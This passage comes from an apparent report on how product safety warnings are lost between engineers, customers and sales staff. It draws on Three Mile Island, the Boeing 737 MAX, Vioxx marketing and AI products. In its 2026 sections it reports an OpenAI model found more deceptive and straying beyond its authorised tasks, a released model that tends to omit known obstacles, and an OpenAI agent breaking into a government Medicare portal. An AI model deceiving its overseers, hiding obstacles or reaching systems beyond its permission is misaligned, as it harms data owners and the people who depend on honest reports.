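The testers' concern was also too vague to carry much weight. They didn't specify when the problem occurred, how serious it was or what to do about it. Some were thinking mainly about tone and style, which sound about as minor as customer convenience did at General Motors. Boisjoly had a similar problem the night before Challenger's launch. When Marshall asked him to quantify his concern, he admitted he couldn't and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

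The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agreed. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or staff judgement and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early and publish known limitations with small updates as well as large ones.

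This is the company's own account, without the memos and sworn testimony that the shuttle inquiries had. It was also written in hindsight, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If that happens regularly, blocking every launch that feels wrong would hold back many sound updates. A less disruptive response would be to run the conversations that bothered the testers through the old and new models and count the differences. In this case, a few days of testing might have produced a number that decision-makers could weigh alongside the others.

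### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

A warning did stop a release the following year. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

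In 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception, among other problems, as a reason to block a launch, so the decision is evidence that the promise had some effect. It is weaker evidence of how the company would respond to a vague concern, because this warning came from formal tests. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although it was aware that the model tended to omit known obstacles.

Eleven days after the Reuters story, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

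The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

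Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, but an outside evaluator is of little use if staff are afraid to talk to it. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a researcher who is unsure what the policies allow may now say less to METR, including about a failure that managers have not taken seriously. Clear written rules on which test results staff may share with an evaluator, and how, would make this less likely.

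## From the product team to the customer's instructions

Customers learn about a product's dangers mainly from the manuals, bulletins and notices that its supplier sends them. If a supplier discovers a failure and doesn't update these documents, its engineers can discuss the danger for months while customers follow instructions that make it worse.

### The memos before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. Emergency pumps came on to replace the water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which exposed much of the reactor's core. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the flow alone. The commission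 expected the small release of radiation to have a negligible effect on physical health, but it put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more.

The operators judged how much water the cooling system held by a gauge that showed the level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. With the valve at the top of the tank open, steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into the tank. The level therefore rose while the reactor was losing water, and the operators thought the system held too much.

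The same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also trusted the rising level and interfered with the pumps. They were lucky because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who looked into the incident, wrote to several managers in November 1977 to suggest new guidance for operators. Frank Walters, in customer service, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had followed their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran the company's emergency cooling analysis, sent the licensing manager a stronger memo. He warned that at full power the same mistake would make fuel damage "quite possible, perhaps probable", and urged the company to give operators clear instructions.

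Dunn's memo had all four parts of a warning: the condition (water level rising while pressure fell), the failure (an operator shutting off the pumps too early), the size of the harm (possible damage to the core), and the action (leaving the pumps on until the water was safely below its boiling point).

A technical question then delayed the new instructions. In August 1978 Donald Hallman, a customer-service manager, asked Bruce Karrasch, whose group handled how the plant's systems worked together, whether leaving the pumps on could fill the entire cooling system with water and strain its valves. The question was sensible, since operators learned to avoid that. But Hallman's department held back the instructions while it waited for a clear answer, and it still didn't have one when the accident happened nearly eight months later.

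People outside the company had also seen the danger. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the misleading water level and gave the results to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither organisation told the companies running the plants. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues without reaching a decision on them.

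A new instruction might not have prevented the accident. The commission investigating the accident also blamed poor training and a control room in which more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, so a confused operator could have overlooked the instruction. But operators could read the existing procedures as supporting the wrong action, and a clear instruction would at least have corrected that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also failed to pass on much the same warning. In October 1979 it began to investigate whether the supplier had broken a federal rule on reporting defects, as the title of its *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* indicates.

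### How MCAS left the pilots' manual

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual it supplied to pilots.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Two sensors, one on each side of the plane, measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. If the angle became too steep, MCAS moved part of the tail to lower the nose. MCAS used only one of the sensors at a time.

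Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and Boeing had made this a design goal. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). They decided to use the name MCAS internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system. A Boeing employee who checked certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the plan.

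The description was technically correct, but it suggested that pilots already knew how the system would behave. Investigators of the Indonesian crash pointed out that MCAS moves the tail faster than Speed Trim does, and that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake one for the other.

Boeing originally told the FAA that MCAS would rarely activate, so the agency did not review it in detail. During test flights in 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful by extending it to lower speeds and raising the largest movement it could make at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing the change, according to *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020), which describes an investigation by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General.

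On 30 March 2016, hours after the programme's leaders approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. It told the agency that the system operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA agreed.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training did not (AIN, 2020). A panel of aviation regulators from several countries found that Boeing's information about MCAS had been "delivered to disconnected groups", which made its implications hard to recognise. Each group could have received accurate information and still been unable to see that a stronger MCAS called for more training.

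Pilots did not immediately get the warning even after the first crash. Boeing's bulletin of 6 November 2018 described how bad sensor data could push the nose down, but did not mention MCAS. Boeing explained MCAS to airlines four days later. Several FAA engineers said they first saw a full picture of the system in January 2019, according to The Columbian. The agency's review found Boeing's safety assessment too unclear for an independent reader to fully understand how MCAS worked. Managers were still considering that review when the second plane crashed.

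### Misunderstanding or concealment?

Boeing denies hiding MCAS. In a 2020 letter to the House committee, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about the system by name and had described it as new. Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the crashes, said the manual was meant to contain what pilots needed to fly the plane, without educating them on "system details". That aim is reasonable, since explaining every piece of software could make the important instructions harder to find.

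The Inspector General's 2021 audit partly supports Boeing. According to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*, the audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, and that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its report, accepts that Boeing disclosed the existence of MCAS. It objects to how Boeing described the system, because the minutes of the 2013 meeting give cost and training as the reasons for that description and don't mention helping pilots. It also criticises Boeing for not sharing a 2012 simulator result, in which one of the company's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly and judged the outcome "catastrophic". But the committee found it difficult to know whether the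 omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement.

The answer probably changes over time. The employees who met in 2013 could not have been hiding the more powerful version, because it did not exist yet. Whoever asked to remove MCAS from the manual in March 2016 may not have heard about a redesign approved the same day. But in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots learned about the change around November 2016 and concealed it from the FAA group that set training requirements. In January 2017 Boeing asked the FAA to delete MCAS from another training document. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud, but Boeing's admission makes it hard to call this last stage a misunderstanding.

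### The alert that did not work

A second omission on the same plane dates from 2015. The MAX was supposed to show pilots the message "AOA DISAGREE" when its two angle sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This alert was standard equipment, but that year a supplier correcting an unrelated software fault accidentally made the alert depend on a separate dial that airlines had to buy as an extra. Boeing tested and approved the correction without noticing. Fewer than one plane in five had the dial, so the alert did not work on the others.

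Boeing discovered this in August 2017, three months after the MAX began carrying passengers, and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. In October an employee wrote that pilots still needed a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". A colleague instead recommended a Fleet Team Digest, a more routine notice to airlines, because the fault was not considered a safety issue and pilots had no special procedure for it. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not explain why.

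A year after the discovery, Boeing gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that pictured and described a working alert. By the time a Lion Air plane crashed that October, Boeing had delivered about 200 planes on which the alert did not work, including the one that crashed.

Boeing and the FAA maintain that the alert was not critical to safety. It gave pilots extra information and did not tell them to do anything. But on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, when the faulty sensor was already installed, a working alert might have prompted the crew, and then the mechanics, to look for the fault. The manual also gave pilots a reason to trust the sensors whenever the message didn't appear. Boeing says its senior leaders learned of the problem only after the crash. Muilenburg later told Congress that the company had made a mistake.

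Before August 2017 the manual's error was an honest one. After that, people at Boeing knew the manual was wrong and kept supplying it, even if they believed the alert was unimportant. Classifying the fault as minor affected the notice to customers as well as the repair, much as General Motors' "customer convenience" label had affected its handling of the ignition switch defect. A safer rule would be to correct any false statement in a manual promptly, however minor the part it describes.

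### Warnings inside AI answers

People rarely read a manual before asking a chatbot about their health, so the most useful place for a warning is often the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested whether models released between 2022 and 2025 still included one. They gave the models 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions) and searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model cannot give professional medical advice.

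| Type of request | Earlier models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% of answers had a disclaimer (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

The models that interpreted images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. For written questions, disclaimers were especially rare when the user asked about an emergency, a drug interaction or a laboratory result, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

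The fall is large, but the study defined disclaimers narrowly. As eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* points out, advice to see a doctor did not count. If someone described crushing chest pain and the model answered, "Call an ambulance now," the study would record an answer without a disclaimer, although the answer tells the user exactly what to do. "I am not a doctor" would count as a disclaimer, although it is as vague as the "may generate harmful content" disclaimers on some model cards.

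One argument for removing disclaimers as models improve is that a disclaimer attached to every answer cannot help a user pick out the unreliable ones. If a model is right 99% of the time, the same warning appears on 99 correct answers for every wrong one. People who see it daily may stop reading it, and it could make someone doubt correct and urgent advice.

Sharma and colleagues disagree. Morton quotes them in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* as arguing that even very accurate models "are not a substitute for professional medical advice" and that users may overestimate an answer that has no disclaimer. Rising accuracy also makes mistakes harder to catch, because a user who has had 50 good answers has little reason to check the next one. Total mistakes can also rise as accuracy improves if use grows enough. A model that is wrong 10% of the time makes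 100,000 mistakes in a million health answers, while one that is wrong 1% of the time makes 200,000 in 20 million.

Both arguments favour specific warnings over general ones. A chatbot asked whether two drugs are safe together could explain that the answer depends on the dose and on kidney function, and suggest calling a pharmacist with those details. Sharma and colleagues likewise want disclaimers that fit the medical situation. Counting stock phrases would miss many such warnings, so later studies need a broader measure. In 2026 a team including the physician Florian Reis moved towards one by studying disclaimers and referrals to care together, for questions of differing urgency.

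The 2025 figures may not describe the models people use now, and they cannot show whether the developers removed the disclaimers on purpose. When a reporter asked OpenAI in 2025 whether it had deliberately reduced them, the company did not say. It pointed to its terms of service, which state that its models' answers are not for diagnosing health conditions. The warning still existed, but someone worried about a lump is unlikely to read the terms of service.

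### An email to a public inbox

A warning can also arrive too late to help much. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later.

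Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives enough dates to divide up the delay:

| Period | Approximate length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August | 58 days | OpenAI had not noticed the breach |
| Mid-August to 10 September | 26 days | OpenAI knew and was investigating |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia, the agency responsible, had the email but had not told the national cybersecurity agency |
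| 15 to 22 September | 7 days | Services Australia had not yet contacted OpenAI for details |

More than two-thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the breach only when it reviewed old training and testing activity after another incident in July. Better monitoring of its agents might have shortened that delay, but faster notification would not have.

The 26-day delay is harder to defend. OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early notice may name the wrong system or cause needless alarm, but the government could have started checking its records and closing the gap with only the date, the website's address and a warning that the details might change.

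The email named the affected page and explained that the agent had, without a password, got the server to run instructions sent through a public reporting page. But OpenAI sent it to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when the two met earlier in September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*) and complained to Altman about the late disclosure. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts showing that his own government had also been slow. An agency that treats a breach report like ordinary correspondence can lose nearly two weeks after the supplier has notified it.

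### Who had to tell the customer

These failures differ in who was responsible for the final step:

| Case | Who could have given the warning | Why it was missing or late |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Babcock & Wilcox's customer-service department, or the NRC | The department was waiting for another group to answer a question, and the NRC did not contact the plants |
| MCAS | Boeing, which wrote the manual, with the FAA's approval | Boeing wanted to avoid extra training, and the FAA staff who approved training did not know about the redesign |
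| The sensor alert | Boeing | Boeing drafted a notice and did not send it |
| Medical disclaimers | The model's developer, or a company that builds a health product on the model | Developers have not fully explained the decline |
| The Medicare breach | OpenAI | OpenAI found the breach late, then waited to complete its investigation |

Babcock & Wilcox had the clearest ownership problem. Dunn could write the warning but not send it to customers. Hallman, who could help get it sent, didn't have the answer he needed. A manager with authority over both could have set a deadline, or sent temporary instructions that mentioned the open question.

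Giving Boeing clearer responsibility would have helped less, because it was already clear that the company wrote its own manuals. Boeing also stood to pay for any extra training that a fuller manual led to. Someone outside the aircraft programme needed the power to insist that the manual include MCAS, and the FAA could do this only if its training staff heard what its flight-test staff already knew.

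Medical disclaimers raise a newer problem, because a model's developer can change the customer's "instructions" without editing any document. A company might build a health app on a model that adds its own disclaimers, then lose them when the developer updates the model. The developer could reasonably expect the app to provide the warning, while the company expects it from the model. To avoid this, the two could agree in the contract who provides the warning, and the company could check the model's answers to a fixed set of medical questions after every update.

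## From the product team to sales and marketing

Hospital staff usually hear about a product from a salesperson before any of them open the manual. The best measurements of what happens to a warning at this stage come from medicine, because researchers can compare a regulator's review of a drug with what doctors later read and hear about it.

### What drug labels leave out

In the United States, a drug's label is pages of dense prescribing information for doctors. The drug company writes it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Before approval, FDA reviewers may spend up to a year on the trial data. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two doctors at Dartmouth, argued in *Lost in Transmission* (2009) that much of what the reviewers learn never reaches the label.

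One of their examples was Zometa, a drug for cancer patients with too much calcium in their blood. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Prescription* (2009), two trials found that 8 milligrams worked no better than 4 and carried a higher risk of kidney damage and death. The FDA's reviewers noted both risks, but the label did not mention the higher death rate. A doctor whose patient was not responding to 4 milligrams might therefore have tried 8 without knowing that the higher dose increased the risk of death and was unlikely to help.

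Labels can also omit how little a drug does, which matters because doctors weigh side effects against benefits. In laboratory tests of the sleeping pill Rozerem, people took 38 minutes to fall asleep on a placebo. On the drug, adults over 64 took 31 minutes and younger adults took 24. The volunteers themselves noticed no improvement in their sleep. International Business Times' *Key information missing from U.S. drug labels* reports that the label left out both results. Sepracor, which made a rival pill, responded to the criticism by saying it gives more detail to any healthcare provider who asks. But doctors are unlikely to ask unless they suspect something is missing.

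Commercial motives cannot explain all of these gaps. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* (Davis, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 cancer drugs that European regulators approved for 32 uses between 2017 and 2019. The regulators' assessors had doubts about the evidence for almost all of them, but the documents for doctors and patients rarely mentioned those doubts. Of the summaries for doctors, which manufacturers draft, 72% reported whether there was evidence that the drug extended life, compared with only 13% of the summaries for the public, which the regulator's staff write. The staff had nothing to sell and may have left this information out to keep the summaries short and readable.

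Schwartz and Woloshin asked the FDA to publish a standard summary of each review, including the reviewers' doubts. Seventeen years later, Woloshin co-wrote *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that describes a similar problem. The paper argues that accounts of trial evidence can become steadily more optimistic as they pass from regulators to marketing departments and social media influencers.

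### What sales representatives told doctors

Sales representatives pass on even less safety information than the label contains. Mintzes, Lexchin and colleagues (2013), in *Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives and Patient Safety*, asked 255 family doctors in Vancouver, Montreal, Sacramento and Toulouse to report on consecutive sales visits. The doctors described 1,692 promotions of individual drugs.

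A promotion contained "minimally adequate safety information" if the representative mentioned at least one approved use, one serious side effect, one common side effect and one type of patient who should not take the drug. The representative also had to avoid unqualified claims of safety and unapproved uses. About 29 of the 1,692 promotions (1.7%) passed. "We actually set the bar quite low," Mintzes told CityNews 1130 in *Doctors often not informed of drugs’ harmful effects during sales visits* (2013). A representative could mention liver damage, for example, without saying how often it happened, and still pass.

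France had the strictest rules on promotion, and representatives in Toulouse mentioned a harm in 61% of promotions, compared with 39% in Sacramento and 34% in the Canadian cities. But representatives in all four cities mentioned a serious side effect in only 5% to 6% of promotions, although 45% of the promotions were for drugs that carry the FDA's "black box" warning of serious risks. The French rules may have encouraged representatives to mention harms, but not the most serious ones.

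The doctors rated the scientific information as good or excellent in 54% of promotions and were ready to prescribe the drug after 64%. They may have already known about the risks, but it is also hard to notice that a warning is missing if one has never heard it. The study relied on the doctors' reports, and a promotion could fail because a doctor forgot one detail, so the 1.7% figure may be slightly too low. But a warning that a doctor forgot before filling in the form probably would not have protected many patients.

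Forgetting also cannot explain why the mistakes all help the seller. *Medicines Information and the Regulation of the Promotion of Pharmaceuticals* reviews studies of sales talks in Finland, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and France. Representatives often omitted harms, and their inaccurate statements consistently favoured the drug they were promoting. If the errors had only been careless, some would have made the drug look worse.

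### How Merck prepared its staff for questions about Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A congressional committee obtained more than 20,000 pages of Merck's documents, including training material for the 3,000 representatives who promoted Vioxx. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) summarised the documents for the committee's Democratic members.

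The first clear sign of danger came in March 2000 from a Merck trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in more than 8,000 patients. About 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. That is five times the risk, or four extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients over roughly nine months.

A month later, Merck gave its representatives a pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card, which left out VIGOR. It combined older trials to suggest that patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on similar painkillers. The older trials could not support this because fewer than 300 of their patients had taken the VIGOR dose for more than six months, compared with about 4,000 in VIGOR. An FDA reviewer told the committee's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors the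 pamphlet's death rates.

The card also appears to have overstated the amount of data. It cited 3,595 "person-years" of treatment with Vioxx, but the research abstract it was based on described 3,595 patients who took the drug for an average of 5.5 months. That comes to about 1,650 person-years.

As more evidence appeared, Merck sent its representatives new instructions:

| Date | New information about the heart risk | What Merck told its representatives |
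|---|---|---|
| February 2001 | An FDA advisory committee voted that doctors should hear about the VIGOR results | Do not bring up the committee or VIGOR, and if a doctor asks, reply, "I cannot discuss the study with you" |
| May 2001 | The New York Times questioned the drug's safety | Show doctors the card and read its death rates aloud |
| August 2001 | A medical journal article urged caution for patients at risk of heart disease | Stay confident about safety, and use the card if a doctor asks |
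| April 2002 | A new label described the VIGOR results | Emphasise the label's statement that the significance of the findings is "unknown" |

Following the last instruction, Merck's representatives used the word "unknown" to reassure doctors, when it could have given doctors a reason to be careful. The FDA had proposed a warning that gave the fivefold risk and advised caution for patients with heart disease. Merck resisted for about six months. The final label listed the risk as a "precaution", which is weaker than a "warning", and left out a graph showing how the risk grew with longer use.

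At a hearing in May 2005, Merck vice president Dennis Erb defended the company's sales presentations as "accurate and balanced", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal*. Erb said the card omitted the VIGOR trial because it was not in the drug's approved prescribing information, and that the trial's results were public. Merck had also answered about 123,000 written questions from doctors.

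The science was also in dispute. Merck thought that naproxen might have protected patients' hearts, which would make Vioxx look dangerous by comparison. California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx* reports that the company's general counsel, Kenneth Frazier, pointed to two placebo-controlled trials in Alzheimer's patients that had found no increased risk. A training document called "Dodge Ball Vioxx" gave "DODGE!" as the suggested response to some safety questions. Frazier said it was part of a game that taught representatives to use FDA-approved language, and that a "dodge" card let a team pass on a question.

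The scientific dispute could justify telling doctors about both interpretations, but hiding the trial from them went beyond honest simplification. Erb's explanation that VIGOR was left off the card because it was not in the label is also weak, since the analysis on the card was not in the label either. Merck asked the FDA in 2002 to add data from the same older trials used in that analysis to the label, and the FDA refused because the trials were too different to combine. Waxman adds that federal rules allowed representatives to discuss safety concerns that the label did not mention.

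Waxman had no comparable documents from other drug companies, so the memo cannot show whether Merck was unusual. Erb testified that the marketing department created the card and that the legal and medical departments would have reviewed and approved it. An AI company that relies on a similar review to catch misleading sales material should therefore check that the reviewers compare each claim with the latest test results and can reject it.

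### ShotSpotter's accuracy guarantee

ShotSpotter uses microphones, software and human reviewers to detect gunfire and alert the police. In 2017 Paul Greene, a forensic analyst at the company, testified in an attempted murder trial in San Francisco. At the time, the company guaranteed 80% accuracy, and Greene said that its sales and marketing department, not its engineers, had put the guarantee together. "We need to give them a number," he said, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Courtroom testimony reveals accuracy of SF gunshot sensors a ‘marketing’ ploy* (2017).

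Greene also testified that the system had first placed the shooting about a block from where a later analysis put it. Nobody had retested the sensors in that neighbourhood since they were installed, although new buildings and taller trees had changed how sound travelled there. The company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, called the 80% figure "basically our subscription warranty" and said customers usually got much better results.

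A sales department can reasonably choose a warranty level, because a warranty is a promise about when the customer gets compensation. But a police chief or a juror may mistake "80% accurate" for a test result.

When VICE News cited the testimony in 2021, ShotSpotter (2021) accused it of twisting the analyst's words. The company said its system had been 97% accurate in 2019 and 2020, based on reports from police departments, while it promised 90% in its contracts. These figures are compatible with Greene's testimony, because a sales team can choose the number in a guarantee while someone else measures performance. The company, now called SoundThinking, says it pays penalties if it misses the 90% target.

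The 97% figure is also weak because it depends on what customers report. Suppose the system sends 1,000 alerts and the police report 30 as wrong. If the company counts all the others as correct, accuracy is 97%. But officers might have found nothing at the locations of 200 other alerts and never reported it. Some of those alerts could have been false, although finding nothing does not prove that nobody fired a gun. ShotSpotter does not explain in its statement how it counts such cases. A buyer would also need to know that the company does not guarantee that it will detect shots fired inside cars or buildings.

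### Pieces Technologies and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), a law firm, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same number. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the claims were probably inaccurate and had deceived hospitals, and he settled with the company in 2024. Paxton used the state's ordinary consumer protection law, so this kind of case does not require a special law on AI.

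It takes a lot of evidence to support such a low rate. If the rate is per summary, a reviewer who checked 10,000 summaries and found no severe errors would have shown very little, because a system with ten times the advertised error rate would still produce a clean sample of that size more than a third of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, the reviewer would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error:

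chance of finding no errors = (1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 5%

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. That was enough material for such a test, but a hospital could not tell from the advertised rate how many summaries anyone had checked, or who had decided which errors were "severe".

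The settlement addresses part of this problem. According to State AG Report, Pieces must disclose in its marketing any known risk of error, what its metrics mean, and how it calculates them. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* says the company can have an outside auditor substantiate its claims instead of explaining the metrics. An audit would give hospitals a better reason to trust the number, but a nurse would still need the definition of "severe" to know which errors the number leaves out.

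Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it stated its hallucination rate accurately, according to HIPAA Journal. It also complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, though the state can end it after one if the company asks. No court determined the true error rate, so the case is better evidence of what a regulator expects an AI company to disclose than of how often this software made mistakes.

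### Why warnings drop out of a sales pitch

Pay is the most obvious reason. In 2000 Merck offered representatives $2,000 for each of three market-share targets that Vioxx reached. A representative who advised a doctor not to give Vioxx to patients with heart disease would have made those targets harder to reach. Someone selling AI software on commission is in the same position when a hospital asks about a use for which the software is unreliable. Many sellers may also sincerely believe the pitch, as the certainty trough predicts. Merck made this more likely by dividing journal articles into "approved" ones and "background" ones that representatives could not discuss with doctors.

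A sales visit also leaves little time to explain the conditions attached to a claim. Merck taught its hospital representatives to describe a suitable patient, ask questions that steered the conversation, deliver a "compelling message", deal with "obstacles" and close by asking the doctor for a specific action. Merck counted a doctor's worry about heart attacks as an obstacle, and told representatives to deal with it quickly and return to the drug's benefits. AI companies face similar pressure to reduce their test results to one memorable number. A salesperson can quickly say that a gunshot detector is "97% accurate", but needs longer to explain that the figure comes from police reports and that the guarantee excludes shots fired indoors.

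A software supplier can withdraw the pitch's promises in the contract, with a clause stating that the written agreement replaces all earlier promises or that the supplier does not guarantee accurate results. The salesperson can still make a broad claim, because the supplier's lawyers have limited what the supplier will pay if the claim is wrong. The hospital lawyer who reads the contract may not have heard the pitch that the doctor heard, and the doctor may never see the contract. A buyer can expose the difference by asking the supplier to put the advertised figure into the contract, with a definition and a penalty for missing it. ShotSpotter's contracts include a penalty for missing a figure seven points lower than the one the company publicises.

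### Do caveats put people off?

Sellers may also leave out warnings because they worry the audience will lose interest. Bott, Bratton and colleagues ran four experiments to test this idea in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (2019). In one, people read short science stories that ended with no caveat, a general call for more research, or that call plus a specific reason for it. On a 0 to 100 scale, the general caveat lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 14 points, and the specific one by about 19. Ratings of how interesting the stories were changed by less than half a point.

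The researchers found that interest differed by 10 points between stories on appealing topics and stories on dull ones, while adding a caveat made almost no difference. In a mock newsroom, 29 journalism students chose which press releases deserved coverage, and caveats had no detectable effect on their choices. This fits the earlier finding that caveats did not seem to reduce coverage of university press releases. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found the same in a larger set of 996 releases. It also found that news stories were much more likely to include a caveat if the press release had one.

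These results are only partly reassuring for a salesperson. People risk almost nothing by reading a news story, while a hospital that buys software risks its money and its patients' safety. Interest may get a seller a meeting, but the buyer also needs confidence in the product, and the caveats reduced that confidence. A seller could reasonably worry that an honest warning will lose some sales. Some of those sales would have been to customers the product doesn't suit, so losing them is good for patients and may save the supplier from complaints and lawsuits.

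In another of the experiments, Bott and colleagues gave some readers nonsense caveats, which began with words such as "One limitation" but then described something irrelevant. These caveats still made the researchers seem less confident, by about 6 points. A vague disclaimer could therefore make a buyer warier of an AI product without helping anyone at the hospital decide which uses to avoid.

The experiments measured people's impressions, so they cannot show how a warning affects purchases. An AI company could test this by randomly assigning potential customers to hear its usual pitch or the same pitch with one specific limitation added. It could then compare how many in each group bought the product, how many cancelled within a year, and how many of the customers' staff could say when not to rely on it.

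## From the supplier's warning to the customer's daily use

A warning can reach the customer and still change nothing. Sometimes it lacks one of its four parts, so the user cannot tell whether it applies or what to do. In other cases it is complete, but nothing obliges anyone to follow it.

### How long is "very long"?

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot missile battery meant to shoot it down never fired, because its radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. Four days earlier, the Army office responsible for the Patriot's software had warned users about this fault. According to the US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the message said that "very long run times" could throw off the radar's aim and that a software fix was on its way, but it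 did not define "very long".

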